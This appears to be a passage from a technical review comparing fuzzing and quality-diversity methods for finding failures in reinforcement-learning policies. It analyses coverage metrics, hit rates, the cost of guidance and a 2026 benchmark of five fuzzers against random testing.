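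CureFuzz's guidance also takes less time to compute than MDPFuzz's. In CARLA with the reinforcement-learning policy, it took 0.008 seconds per test, compared with 0.855 seconds for MDPFuzz. In BipedalWalker, the times were 0.011 and 0.970 seconds. Passing a state through two small networks takes less work than evaluating ten Gaussian components for every state and every pair of states. These times exclude running the policy, so they presumably also exclude the extra episode needed for $r'$.

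### Coverage depends on the size of the bins

To measure how widely each system searched, He, Yang and colleagues divided the range of each number in the state space into equal bins. This creates a grid, and coverage is the share of its cells that a system reached. They counted distinct failures in the same way, as the number of cells that contain at least one failure. The results for the CARLA reinforcement-learning policy show how much the number of bins matters:

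| Measure | Bins | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5 | 7.3% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| Coverage | 10 | 1.3% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Coverage | 100 | 0.003% | 0.0024% | 0.01% |
| Distinct failures | 5 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 10.0 |
| Distinct failures | 10 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 30.2 |
| Distinct failures | 100 | 29.8 | 20.6 | 89.4 |

MDPFuzz covers more than G-Model with 5 bins, less with 10, and more with 100. CureFuzz's lead over MDPFuzz in distinct failures grows from 11% to 200%, although the failures are the same in every row.

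If the range from 0 to 1 is split into 5 equal bins, failures at 0.21 and 0.39 count as one, even though they are far apart. Failures at 0.199 and 0.201 count as two because a boundary lies between them. With 100 bins, the first pair counts as two, but so do many pairs of near duplicates. The number of coarse bins with failures therefore shows whether a system searched widely, while the number of fine bins increases mostly when it runs many slightly different tests.

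The effect is most extreme in Cooperative Navigation, where Mazouni and Gotlieb count 12 numbers in each test input. With 100 bins for each number, the grid has $100^{12} = 10^{24}$ cells. MDPFuzz's reported coverage of $5 \times 10^{-19}$ therefore amounts to about 500,000 cells. That is close to the average of about 531,200 mutated starts per run in its original evaluation, so nearly every test must have landed in its own cell, and coverage is little more than a count of the tests. The number of distinct failures is similarly uninformative, since CureFuzz's 85 failures occupy 85 cells.

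In ACAS Xu, the fine grid, with 100 bins, shows that most failures are close neighbors of other failures. CureFuzz's 268 failures occupy only 17 cells, and MDPFuzz's 183 occupy 9. Curiosity increased the total number of failures almost sixfold, from 46 to 268, but only about doubled the number of distinct failures, from 7.8 to 17.

Reaching more cells also does not guarantee more failures. G-Model had the lowest coverage in Cooperative Navigation but found the most failures. For the CARLA reinforcement-learning policy, CureFuzz without curiosity covered about a third more of the fine grid than MDPFuzz but found fewer than half as many failures.

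### Better tests or more tests

He, Yang and colleagues gave every system the same amount of time but do not report how many tests each ran. CureFuzz computes its guidance faster than MDPFuzz, so it may have found more failures only because it ran more tests. The timing and coverage figures allow a rough check of this.

Speed cannot explain why CureFuzz found more failures in CARLA. A test took about 12 seconds in MDPFuzz's original evaluation, so saving 0.85 seconds per test would allow only about 8% more tests, but CureFuzz found 146% more failures for one policy and 110% more for the other. Unless the simulator ran far faster in the CureFuzz experiments, CureFuzz's tests must have been more likely to end in failure.

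In ACAS Xu, speed alone could explain CureFuzz's 46% lead in failures found. MDPFuzz's computations took 0.231 seconds per test, and CureFuzz's took 0.005. If an episode takes about half a second to run, that difference is enough to produce the whole lead at the same hit rate. Episodes may have been shorter, since an entire test took 0.27 seconds in MDPFuzz's original evaluation, including the density calculation. With shorter episodes, the difference in speed would produce an even larger lead, so CureFuzz's hit rate may have been *lower* than MDPFuzz's.

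Cooperative Navigation looks similar. CureFuzz covers about a million cells of the fine grid, twice as many as MDPFuzz. If it covers more cells because it ran twice as many tests, then finding 62% more failures is not evidence of better guidance. This estimate is very rough because the margin of error on the coverage figure is half the figure.

For BipedalWalker, coverage is the share of possible ground arrangements that the fuzzer tried. CureFuzz covered about 6.5 times as many as MDPFuzz and found 5.2 times as many failures, so each new terrain was slightly less likely to make the robot fall than with MDPFuzz. Adding curiosity to CureFuzz increased coverage by 75% and failures by 79%. In this environment, curiosity seems to have made the fuzzer try more terrains without making it better at choosing dangerous ones. That is still useful if the fuzzer would otherwise repeat the same few terrains.

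### What the ablation leaves open

Without curiosity, CureFuzz found fewer failures in every model, with 44% fewer in BipedalWalker and 84% fewer in the CARLA reinforcement-learning policy. The full version stayed ahead throughout the 12 hours. The curiosity score takes only a few thousandths of a second to compute, so a difference in speed cannot explain this result, although it could explain the result of the replication's equal-time comparison of MDPFuzz with the coverage-free fuzzer.

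But the ablated fuzzer is surprisingly weak. It found fewer failures than MDPFuzz for four of the five models, and only a quarter as many in ACAS Xu, but the replication's coverage-free fuzzer easily beat MDPFuzz there. Both fuzzers lack a novelty measure, so the difference probably comes from how they choose seeds. The coverage-free fuzzer picks them by sensitivity, while the ablated CureFuzz is more likely to pick seeds with low rewards or unstable endings, and the exponential in its energy formula can make it pick the same few seeds repeatedly.

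Curiosity may therefore have compensated for a weakness that a better fuzzer would not have had. Removing the curiosity score also affects both which seeds are chosen and which new ones are added to the pool. Without it, the pool grows only when a mutation lowers the reward. As with MDPFuzz, a version that added new seeds at random would separate the effect of novelty from that of a larger pool.

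The main comparison leaves out both the coverage-free fuzzer and random testing. The 2024 replication gives a rough idea of how the coverage-free fuzzer might have done, though the two studies used different code and budgets. With equal numbers of tests, the coverage-free fuzzer beat MDPFuzz by 175% in ACAS Xu, compared with CureFuzz's 46%. In CARLA it beat MDPFuzz by only 33%, so CureFuzz would probably still have led there.

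CureFuzz also shares code with MDPFuzz, the system it was meant to outperform. The readme for the *ICSE-2024 Replication Package for CUREFUZZ*, hosted on GitHub by soarsmu, states that the repository builds on the original MDPFuzz repository, and the CureFuzz paper confirms that the mutation code comes from there. Using the same mutations makes the comparison with MDPFuzz fairer, but the results may reflect the bugs that Mazouni and Gotlieb later found in that code.

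Lin and colleagues compared CureFuzz with random testing on four policies that each fail in fewer than 0.3% of random tests. They measured how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 runs. The last column below gives a steadier estimate of the average for random testing, calculated from the number of failures they found in 100,000 random tests of each policy.

| Environment | CureFuzz | Random testing | Random testing, expected from the failure rate |
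|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 2,183 | 492 | 442 |
| Lunar Lander | 614 | 533 | 610 |
| Mountain Car | 1,502 | 2,177 | 1,786 |
| Humanoid (a simulated robot with arms and legs) | 1,117 | 1,261 | 893 |

CureFuzz appears to beat random testing in Mountain Car and Humanoid, but its lead in Humanoid disappears if we use the expected number instead of the 20-run average. Its lead in Mountain Car is small enough to be due to chance. In Cart Pole, CureFuzz needed more than four times as many tests as random testing.

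The experiment's starting conditions may explain much of the Cart Pole result. Lin and colleagues gave CureFuzz 2,000 random starts from which the policy had succeeded, and did not count these toward its total. A fuzzer that makes small changes to safe starts stays near them for a while, whereas random testing can choose any start. Rewards can't guide the search because every successful Cart Pole episode earns the same amount. That leaves CureFuzz with only novelty and the distance between final states as guidance, and in this task it took longer to find a failure than random testing did.

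Even in the 12-hour runs by Kang and colleagues, CureFuzz found fewer failures than random testing in all three of their environments, including CARLA. The number of failures found in 12 hours is a fairer measure than the time to the first failure for a fuzzer whose strength may be finding many failures over that period.

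## Quality-diversity testing: searching for failures of different kinds

MDPFuzz and CureFuzz measure novelty to find more failures, but a long list of failures can contain little variety. CureFuzz's 268 failures in ACAS Xu occupied only 17 cells of the fine grid. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making variety the aim. A tester learns little more from a hundred versions of one car crash than from the first. Failures of different kinds show the range of mistakes a policy can make and give its developers more to correct.

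*Quality-diversity search* comes from evolutionary computing, where researchers use it to find many good solutions that work in different ways. Normally it collects policies, such as controllers that take a robot out of a maze by different routes. In testing, the policy is fixed, and the search collects starting states that make it behave in different ways. Among starting states that lead to similar behavior, the search keeps the one from which the policy does worst.

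### Keeping the worst test of each kind

The tester defines "similar" by choosing a *behavior descriptor*, a few numbers that summarize what the policy did during an episode. For a spacecraft landing on the moon, these could be its position and speed when it first touched the ground. MAP-Elites, one of the most widely used quality-diversity algorithms, works as follows.

1. **Build a grid.** Divide the range of each number in the descriptor into equal intervals. Each cell of the resulting grid stands for one kind of behavior and has room for one start.
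2. **Fill it at random.** Run the policy from a batch of random starts. Record the descriptor, the total reward and the oracle's verdict for each one, and put the start in the matching cell. If two starts belong in the same cell, keep the one with the lower reward.
3. **Mutate.** Pick a stored start at random and change it slightly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives the addition of Gaussian noise as an example of such a change.
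4. **Run and compare.** Run the policy from the mutated start and find the cell for its behavior, which may be far from its parent's cell. Store the start if the cell is empty or if its reward is lower than that of the start already there.
5. **Repeat** steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out, then read off the stored starts that the oracle flagged.

The search uses the reward because the oracle only shows whether a landing was safe, not how close a safe landing came to a crash.

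Suppose a tester divides the lander's touchdown position into left (below −0.3), middle and right (above 0.3), and its touchdown speed into slow (below 0.3), medium and fast (above 0.6). The grid has nine cells. Six tests might go like this:

| Test | Origin | Position | Speed | Reward | Result | Effect on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 250 | Safe | Fills middle/slow |
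| B | Random | 0.2 | 0.2 | 210 | Safe | Replaces A |
| C | Mutation of B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 230 | Safe | Fills right/slow |
| D | Mutation of C | 0.6 | 0.5 | −40 | Crash | Fills right/medium |
| E | Mutation of D | 0.7 | 0.4 | −20 | Crash | None, because D has a lower reward |
| F | Mutation of B | −0.1 | 0.25 | 240 | Safe | None, because B has a lower reward |

Test C earned a higher reward than its parent, so MDPFuzz's reward test would have rejected it. MAP-Elites keeps it because no earlier landing was slow and to the right, and mutating it leads to the crash in D. Test E is a second failure of the same kind, so the grid ends with three filled cells, one of which contains a failure.

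The search mutated D even though D had already failed, whereas MDPFuzz never mutates a test case that has failed. This difference is unrelated to diversity, but it may help MAP-Elites find more failures than MDPFuzz where failures lie close together.

### Novelty search

An older method, *novelty search*, ignores the reward. *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (2025) traces it to work by Lehman and Stanley on deceptive mazes, where ordinary optimization settles on poor solutions. A robot that always moves closer to the exit can get stuck in a dead end, while one that keeps going somewhere new eventually gets out. Quality-diversity algorithms such as MAP-Elites later reintroduced the reward.

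Mazouni and colleagues measured a test's novelty as the average distance from its descriptor to the three nearest earlier ones. In the lander example, the distances from E to D, C and B are 0.14, 0.28 and 0.54, so E has a novelty of 0.32. Among the first four tests, A, B and C are the nearest to F, which has a novelty of 0.39. Novelty search therefore ranks F, a safe landing, above E, a crash.

Preferring unusual behavior is harmless if the aim is to see everything the policy can do. It helps find failures only if unusual behavior tends to be bad, which depends on what the descriptor measures.

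### The first experiments

Mazouni and colleagues compared MAP-Elites and novelty search with random testing and MDPFuzz in three environments. Each method ran 5,000 tests, and they repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. MAP-Elites and MDPFuzz spent the first 1,000 tests on random starts. Each behavior descriptor had two numbers, and a 50-by-50 grid recorded the behaviors each method reached. They fixed the simulators' randomness, so the same start always produced the same behavior.

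The last three columns show how many more or fewer failures each method found than random testing.

| Environment | Behavior descriptor | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | Position relative to the goal and tilt of the body, averaged over the episode | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar Lander | Horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground | Up to +206% | Up to +152% | About equal |
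| Taxi | Number of actions to pick up the passenger, and number to drop them off afterwards | Up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing in all three environments. Novelty search did better than MAP-Elites in BipedalWalker but worse than random testing in Taxi, and its results varied much more from run to run.

The gain in Lunar Lander is striking because Mazouni and Gotlieb found in their replication that neither version of MDPFuzz beat random testing there, even though the failures were clustered. The MAP-Elites result shows that a search by mutation can exploit those clusters. MAP-Elites probably does well partly because it mutates starts that have already failed. The descriptor may also help, since a lander that hits the ground unusually fast is likely to crash. Searching for new touchdown speeds is then partly a search for crashes, which would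 explain why novelty search also did well.

The evidence that the failures were more *diverse* is weaker. MAP-Elites filled 7% to 14% more cells than random testing, but most of those cells contain safe episodes. It clearly filled more cells with failures only in Lunar Lander, where it filled 189% more than random testing and novelty search filled 138% more. In BipedalWalker, the additional failures were of kinds that random testing also found.

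Even in Lunar Lander, the number of failing cells rose slightly less than the number of failures. At the failure rate in Mazouni and Gotlieb's map, random testing would have found about 25 failures and MAP-Elites about 75. In a grid of 2,500 cells, nearly all of so few failures can fall in different cells, as CureFuzz's did in Cooperative Navigation. Counting failing cells therefore adds little information beyond the number of failures.

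Mazouni and colleagues also measured diversity without the descriptor, by averaging the distance from each episode's final state to its three nearest neighbors. By this measure, the quality-diversity methods' failures in Lunar Lander were up to 30% less diverse than those of random testing. The researchers suggest that the craft first touched down in many different places but then slid or drifted into the same edge of the landscape. The descriptor doesn't reflect this later movement because it records only the first contact.

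The number of failures also affects this measure. If points are spread evenly over an area, tripling their number reduces the distance between neighbors by about 42%, even though they cover the same area. A method that finds more failures therefore tends to look less diverse. This effect also makes MDPFuzz look more diverse in Taxi, where it found the fewest failures and their final states were up to 50% further apart than those of the failures found by random testing.

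Lin and colleagues later tested MAP-Elites on their four policies that rarely fail. In Mountain Car, it needed 656 tests on average to find the first failure, just over a third of the number expected for random testing. It needed about as many tests as random testing in Lunar Lander (567), about twice as many in Humanoid (1,789), and more than three times as many in Cart Pole (1,617).

The rewards probably explain the contrast between Mountain Car and Cart Pole. The car loses one point per step, so a success with a reward of −190 came within ten steps of the time limit. Keeping the lowest-reward run in each cell therefore guides the search toward failures. In Cart Pole, every success earns the same reward, so the search can't use reward to choose between runs until it finds a failure.

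### Choosing the descriptor

To test how much the results depend on the descriptor, Mazouni and colleagues repeated the BipedalWalker experiment with four different pairs of measures. They took these from earlier work on the same robot, which had defined measures such as the torque on its joints, the angle of its hips and how often both feet leave the ground. MAP-Elites beat random testing with all four pairs, by 11.5% to 30%. Novelty search found 90% more failures than random testing with one pair and about 20% fewer with another.

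MAP-Elites is less sensitive to the choice of descriptor because it also uses the reward, which doesn't depend on the descriptor. Its steady results suggest that much of its gain comes from storing and mutating low-reward starts, and less from which behaviors the grid separates. Novelty search has only the descriptor to guide it. A tester cannot know in advance which pair will give +90% and which −20%, and trying several uses up the tests that a good descriptor was supposed to save.

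The choice of descriptor also determines which failures count as different. If the descriptor is average body tilt, a robot's trip over a stump and its missed step on a stair may fall in the same cell and count as the same failure.

*Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, a longer journal version by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, replaces the hand-made descriptor with a generic one that requires no knowledge of the task. It derives this descriptor from repeated runs with the simulator's randomness left on. Repeated runs also address a problem the first experiments avoided, which is that one start can lead to several behaviors and fail only some of the time. However, running each start ten times means that a budget of 5,000 runs covers only 500 starts.

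They report that quality-diversity search worked with the generic descriptor and improved the diversity of failures "without significantly reducing fault discovery". This claim is more modest than the 2024 paper's conclusion that the method also found more failures.

Generic descriptors have done well outside testing too. *Diversity Through Occupancy Measure* applies MAP-Elites to robot movement and maze tasks with a descriptor based on which states a policy visits and how often. This descriptor performed about as well as ones designed for each task.

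The descriptor can also come from inside the policy. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested policies that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Their system, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the colors. At the start of each episode, it records the activations of the network's last hidden layer before the action output and compresses them to a two-number descriptor, which retains about half of their variation.

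Q-DEG ran each policy four times in every environment it generated, for a total of 3,200 runs per search. For two of the three policies, a search that only maximized the failure rate found about as many difficult environments as Q-DEG, but they clustered around a few arrangements. For the third and most robust policy, Q-DEG found a larger number of difficult environments, and they were more varied. Zhao and colleagues measured variety with a separate image-recognition network, so the descriptor that guided the search alone does not explain the result.

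However, activations from the first moment of an episode describe how the policy represents the scene, not what it does next. If the arm misses the bowl in one run and drops it in another, the descriptor may be the same. The method also requires access to the network, which the other fuzzers don't need. The 3,200 runs cover only 800 environments, while the grid has 10,000 cells, so most environments probably had little competition for their cell.

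Q-DEG also addresses a weakness of keeping the worst test in each cell. A start from which no policy could succeed will often have the lowest reward in its cell, so MAP-Elites will keep and mutate it. Zhao and colleagues set an environment's failure rate to zero if all four runs fail, so the search favors environments where the policy succeeds once in four attempts. This removes most impossible tasks, but it also assigns zero to solvable tasks at which the policy always fails, arguably the most serious kind of failure.

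### Diversity as a second objective

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, have the same aim but don't use a grid. They build on INDAGO, a tool by Biagiola and Tonella that trains a small network on records from the policy's training. The network predicts the probability of failure from a given start, so INDAGO can search many candidate starts for those with the highest predicted probability without running the simulator.

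Their system, INDAGO-Nexus, adds a second objective of choosing starts that differ from those already selected. The two objectives often conflict. Suppose three candidates have predicted failure probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and diversity scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9. None is better than another on both counts. INDAGO-Nexus can pick either the first candidate, which has the highest failure probability, or the second, which is the best compromise between the objectives (the *knee point*).

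To judge the results, Bartlett and colleagues use two measures, both calculated only from starts that led to failures:

- **Input diversity** describes how varied the failing starts are. The numbers that define each start are compressed with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and an algorithm called k-means sorts the results into clusters.
- **Output diversity** describes how varied the policy's behavior was. The calculation is the same, but it uses the path that the policy followed in each failing episode.

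Each measure has two versions. The first is the number of clusters that contain failures, which for output diversity is the number of "unique failures". The second is entropy, which is zero if all failures are in one cluster and rises as they spread more evenly over several. If a perfectly even spread scores 100, ten failures split nine to one between two clusters score 47.

The table compares INDAGO-Nexus, using the knee point, with the original INDAGO. All figures are medians over 50 runs.

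| Policy | Unique failures, Nexus / INDAGO | Input entropy, Nexus / INDAGO | Output entropy, Nexus / INDAGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 7 / 5 | 64 / 0 | 62 / 49 |
| Driving along a track | 5.5 / 3 | 57 / 62 | 72 / 34 |
| Humanoid robot walking | 1 / 1 | 0 / 29 | 0 / 0 |

Parking is the clearest example in this literature of finding fewer but more varied failures. INDAGO found more failures in total than INDAGO-Nexus, 14.5 compared with 10, but they fell into fewer clusters. When INDAGO-Nexus selected starts by failure probability instead of the knee point, it found only three or four unique failures, so the compromise between the objectives seems to have helped.

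The driving results are harder to interpret. INDAGO-Nexus searched for varied inputs, but its failing inputs were no more varied than INDAGO's, although its failing drives were more varied. Selecting by failure probability alone also gave slightly more unique failures, a median of 6. The improvement may therefore come from something other than the diversity objective, such as the different evolutionary algorithm.

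Bartlett and colleagues also report that INDAGO-Nexus found its first failure 18% to 67% sooner. However, INDAGO's median time was 150.5 in both Parking and Humanoid, and the middle half of its 50 runs differed by no more than 0.03. A search that depends on chance should vary more, so the figure may reflect a fixed search period rather than when the first failure appeared.

The clustering also has limits. The method adds a cluster only if doing so improves the *silhouette score*, a measure of how well separated the clusters are, by at least 20%. For example, if two clusters score 0.50, three must score at least 0.60. This prevents noise from creating spurious kinds of failure, but it can also merge real ones. The method also pads shorter episodes with zeros, so two crashes into the same wall can look very different if they happen at different times.

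For the humanoid, the method tracks only the robot's vertical movement, so a forward fall and a backward fall may look the same. This may be partly why neither tool found more than one kind of failure. Kang and colleagues later adopted input and output diversity, each measured as a number of clusters, to compare quality-diversity testing with the other fuzzers.

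## The 2026 comparison of five fuzzers with random testing

Most of the results so far come from papers that compared a new fuzzer with only one or two other methods. In July 2026, Kang and colleagues published a comparison of MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, G-Model, SeqDivFuzz, quality-diversity testing (which they call QDFuzz) and random testing, using the same policies, hardware and time limit. MDPFuzz found the most failures in all three environments, but random testing came second in two of them, and the version of MDPFuzz tested probably did not use density guidance.

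### The set-up

Kang and colleagues estimated policies' failure rates from 1,000 random starts and picked those with fairly low rates, because every method would look good on policies that fail too easily.

| Environment | Weights in the policy's network | Failure rate on random starts | Initial seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 134,000 | 1.1% | 10,000 |
| BipedalWalker | 690,000 | 1.6% | 1,000 |
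| CARLA | 1.5 million | 7.2% | 100 |

Each method ran for 12 hours, five times per environment, with the settings its developers recommended. A failure counted only if a second, more robust policy succeeded from the same start.

The CARLA policy fails from one random start in 14, partly because the oracle counts a late arrival as a failure. At 18 seconds per test, random testing finds a failure about every five minutes. Guidance should matter most when failures are rare, but these three policies all fail too often to test that well. The four policies that Lin and colleagues tested are better suited to this because they fail far less often.

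### Failures found in 12 hours

The table shows averages over five runs. The percentages after the failure counts are standard deviations relative to the average.

| Environment | Method | Tests run | Unique failures | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | MDPFuzz | 446,376 | 5,861 ± 1.8% | 1.31% |
| | Random testing | 626,885 | 5,731 ± 2.7% | 0.91% |
| | QDFuzz | 453,012 | 5,455 ± 1.6% | 1.20% |
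| | G-Model | 247,001 | 1,210 ± 3.3% | 0.49% |
| | SeqDivFuzz | 86,868 | 1,048 ± 3.7% | 1.21% |
| | CureFuzz | 86,480 | 1,045 ± 2.0% | 1.21% |
| BipedalWalker | MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 ± 9.1% | 3.32% |
| | Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 ± 0.9% | 1.81% |
| | QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 ± 3.4% | 5.56% |
| | G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 ± 4.6% | 1.04% |
| | CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 ± 0.0% | 1.14% |
| | SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 ± 7.2% | 1.32% |
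| CARLA | MDPFuzz | 1,909 | 291 ± 55.1% | 15.19% |
| | QDFuzz | 2,175 | 195 ± 68.2% | 9.02% |
| | G-Model | 2,380 | 188 ± 9.4% | 7.92% |
| | Random testing | 2,377 | 157 ± 4.5% | 6.61% |
| | CureFuzz | 2,217 | 140 ± 41.6% | 6.33% |
| | SeqDivFuzz | 2,067 | 77 ± 66.9% | 3.81% |

MDPFuzz's lead over random testing is secure only in BipedalWalker, where it found 49% more failures, far more than the variation between runs can explain. In MountainCar, its lead of 2%, or 130 failures, is within the margin of error. In CARLA it led by 85%, but its count varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for its average is about 90 to 490 failures, which includes random testing's 157. G-Model's smaller lead in CARLA is more reliable because its results hardly varied.

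Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz found significantly more failures than every other method. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired runs by size. With five pairs, the usual two-sided version cannot produce a p-value below 0.0625, so the results from a single environment could not have been significant at the 0.05 level. They give each method one grade for all three environments, so they presumably pooled the runs. If they pooled the raw counts, BipedalWalker influenced the result most because its differences run into the thousands.

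The 2026 comparison attributes MDPFuzz's success largely to its speed. Speed helps explain why MDPFuzz beat G-Model, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz in the two simpler environments, but not why it beat random testing, which ran more tests in all three environments. MDPFuzz beat random testing because a larger share of its tests ended in failure.

G-Model's low hit rate in MountainCar may be due to a training problem, though Kang and colleagues do not mention one. Lin and colleagues found that G-Model's generator did not converge and produced starts outside the permitted range. They applied a fix from G-Model's developers that moved these starts to the edge of the range, but the failures in their version of Mountain Car lie near the middle. In 19 of 20 runs, G-Model found no failure in 100,000 tests.

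### When guidance pays for itself

Suppose a method takes $c$ seconds per test and a share $h$ of its tests end in failure. In a time $T$ it runs $T/c$ tests and finds

$$F = \frac{T}{c}\,h$$

failures. Guided fuzzing therefore finds more failures than random testing in the same time only if

$$\frac{h_{\text{guided}}}{h_{\text{random}}} > \frac{c_{\text{guided}}}{c_{\text{random}}}$$

Guidance helps a fuzzer find failures faster than random testing only if it raises the share of tests that end in failure by a larger factor than it raises the time per test. A fuzzer that takes twice as long per test finds failures at the same rate as random testing when its tests are twice as likely to end in failure.

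For MDPFuzz in BipedalWalker, the ratio of hit rates is 3.32/1.81, or about 1.83. Both methods ran for the full 12 hours, so the ratio of time per test follows from the numbers of tests and is 444,764/359,301, or about 1.24. Dividing 1.83 by 1.24 gives 1.48, which matches the lead of 49% apart from rounding. The results have to match because all these figures come from the same counts, but the rule is useful because it separates the quality of the guidance from the time it takes.

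| Environment | Method | Hit rate relative to random testing | Cost per test relative to random testing | Failures relative to random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | MDPFuzz | 1.44 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| | QDFuzz | 1.32 | 1.38 | 0.95 |
| | G-Model | 0.54 | 2.54 | 0.21 |
| BipedalWalker | MDPFuzz | 1.84 | 1.24 | 1.49 |
| | QDFuzz | 3.08 | 3.37 | 0.91 |
| | G-Model | 0.58 | 4.41 | 0.13 |
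| CARLA | MDPFuzz | 2.31 | 1.25 | 1.85 |
| | QDFuzz | 1.36 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| | G-Model | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

QDFuzz has the best guidance in the table, since it tripled the hit rate in BipedalWalker. It still found fewer failures than random testing there because each test took 3.37 times as long. A random test took 0.097 seconds and a QDFuzz test took 0.327, so the guidance added 0.230 seconds. If guidance adds $g$ seconds per test and multiplies the hit rate by $\rho$, it pays when a plain test takes longer than

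$$\frac{g}{\rho - 1}$$

For QDFuzz this is 0.230/2.08, or about 0.11 seconds. QDFuzz would have matched random testing if the simulator had been only 14% slower and the added time and hit rates had stayed the same.

QDFuzz seems to have risen from third place to second in CARLA because the simulator is so slow that guidance adds little to the time each test takes. QDFuzz improved the hit rate by only 36% in CARLA, compared with 208% in BipedalWalker. Kang and colleagues cite its rise as an example of their conclusion that guidance becomes more important as tasks become more complex. MDPFuzz and G-Model fit that conclusion better, since their hit rates relative to random testing were highest in CARLA.

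The same rule applies to the time needed to find a *first* failure, which is $c/h$ on average. Lin and colleagues measured this for MDPFuzz with density guidance on, averaging over 20 runs:

| Environment | Tests to first failure, MDPFuzz / random testing | Cost per test relative to random testing | Seconds to first failure, MDPFuzz / random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 2,341 / 492 | 6.4 | 466 / 15 |
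| Lunar Lander | 616 / 533 | 6.3 | 93 / 13 |
| Mountain Car | 96 / 2,177 | 10.3 | 4.7 / 10.3 |

In Mountain Car, MDPFuzz needed 23 times fewer tests than random testing to find a failure, but each test took about ten times as long, so it took a little under half the time overall. This is MDPFuzz's best result in the comparison by Lin and colleagues, who point out that low rewards lead toward the failures in this task.

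However, the count leaves out the 2,000 successful starts that MDPFuzz received before the search began. Running those episodes would take about nine seconds, even without the density calculation. Including them would eliminate the lead in time and nearly all of the lead in tests. A tester who already has the episodes, perhaps from an earlier evaluation, would keep both leads.

Density guidance was impractical in Humanoid. Lin and colleagues found that analyzing a single test took about 553 seconds, so preparing the 2,000 starts would have taken more than 12 days. When they switched density guidance off, the time per test fell to about the same as for random testing. MDPFuzz then needed an average of 1,268 tests to find a failure, compared with 1,261 for random testing.

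Guidance that adds almost no computation only has to improve the hit rate slightly to beat random testing. Lin and colleagues' own method, Priority Random Testing, spreads tests evenly over the possible starts but begins with those that a person expects to be hardest, such as the most extreme positions and speeds in Cart Pole. It does not use rewards, states or a trained model, and its computation per test was within about 5% of random testing's. It found the first failure after 63 tests in Cart Pole, 70 in Lunar Lander, 444 in Mountain Car and 525 in Humanoid, in each case fewer than random testing needed. Its weakness is that someone has to guess correctly where the difficult starts are. In Mountain Car the guess was slightly off, and MDPFuzz needed fewer tests.

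### Which MDPFuzz won

Kang and colleagues ran an "updated version" of MDPFuzz but do not say whether it still used density guidance. The most likely candidate is the replication authors' package on PyPI, in which density guidance is optional. The package's worked example even tests a MountainCar policy trained with the same algorithm as the one in the 2026 comparison.

Other remarks in the paper suggest that MDPFuzz's density guidance was turned off. Kang and colleagues call MDPFuzz "lightweight" and give it as an example of "sensitivity-driven guidance". They also criticize SeqDivFuzz for spending so much time on coverage calculations, which would be an odd contrast if MDPFuzz did the same. On the other hand, they describe MDPFuzz in their introduction as using Gaussian mixtures, although that passage is about the original system.

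The timings are more informative. In BipedalWalker, an entire MDPFuzz test took 0.12 seconds, only 0.023 seconds more than a random test. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, the CureFuzz paper, reports that MDPFuzz's analysis alone took 0.970 seconds per test in the same environment. Both studies used Intel Xeon processors of the same generation, so processor speed is unlikely to explain the roughly 40-fold difference between 0.023 and 0.970 seconds. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that density guidance more than doubled the running time everywhere except CARLA, but here an MDPFuzz test took only 24% longer than a random test.

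MDPFuzz's overhead also depends on the simulator. It added 0.028 seconds per test in MountainCar, 0.023 in BipedalWalker and about 4.5 in CARLA. Density calculations would not explain this difference, because they take about as long in CARLA as in BipedalWalker, according to the CureFuzz paper's timings. Extra episodes take far longer in CARLA, and MDPFuzz needs them to measure sensitivity even without density guidance. The CARLA figure is rough, because the number of tests varied by a third between runs, but the pattern is what one would expect if measuring sensitivity caused most of the overhead.

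Density guidance might still have been on, if Kang and colleagues used a much faster implementation of it. Either way, their results are not evidence for density guidance, because they did not run MDPFuzz both with and without it. If it was off, the winner of the comparison was a fuzzer that uses only reward and sensitivity and does not measure novelty. The best novelty-based methods would then be QDFuzz, which also uses rewards, and G-Model, and each beat random testing only in CARLA.

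The shared name has already caused confusion. Lin and colleagues cite the same replication as verifying that the density strategy is effective but slow, although Mazouni and Gotlieb concluded that the strategy did not lead to more failures.

### Efficiency and early stopping

CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz both ran out of seeds before their 12 hours were up. They stopped within four hours in MountainCar and within eight in BipedalWalker. Dividing 12 hours by the number of tests would therefore overstate their time per test, so the break-even table omits them.

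In Lin and colleagues' experiments, where early stopping was not an issue, CureFuzz took at most about 20% longer per test than random testing. Its low test counts in MountainCar and BipedalWalker therefore probably reflect early stopping more than slow calculations. SeqDivFuzz, however, was slow in BipedalWalker. If it used the full eight hours, its 7,413 tests took almost four seconds each, about 40 times as long as random tests.

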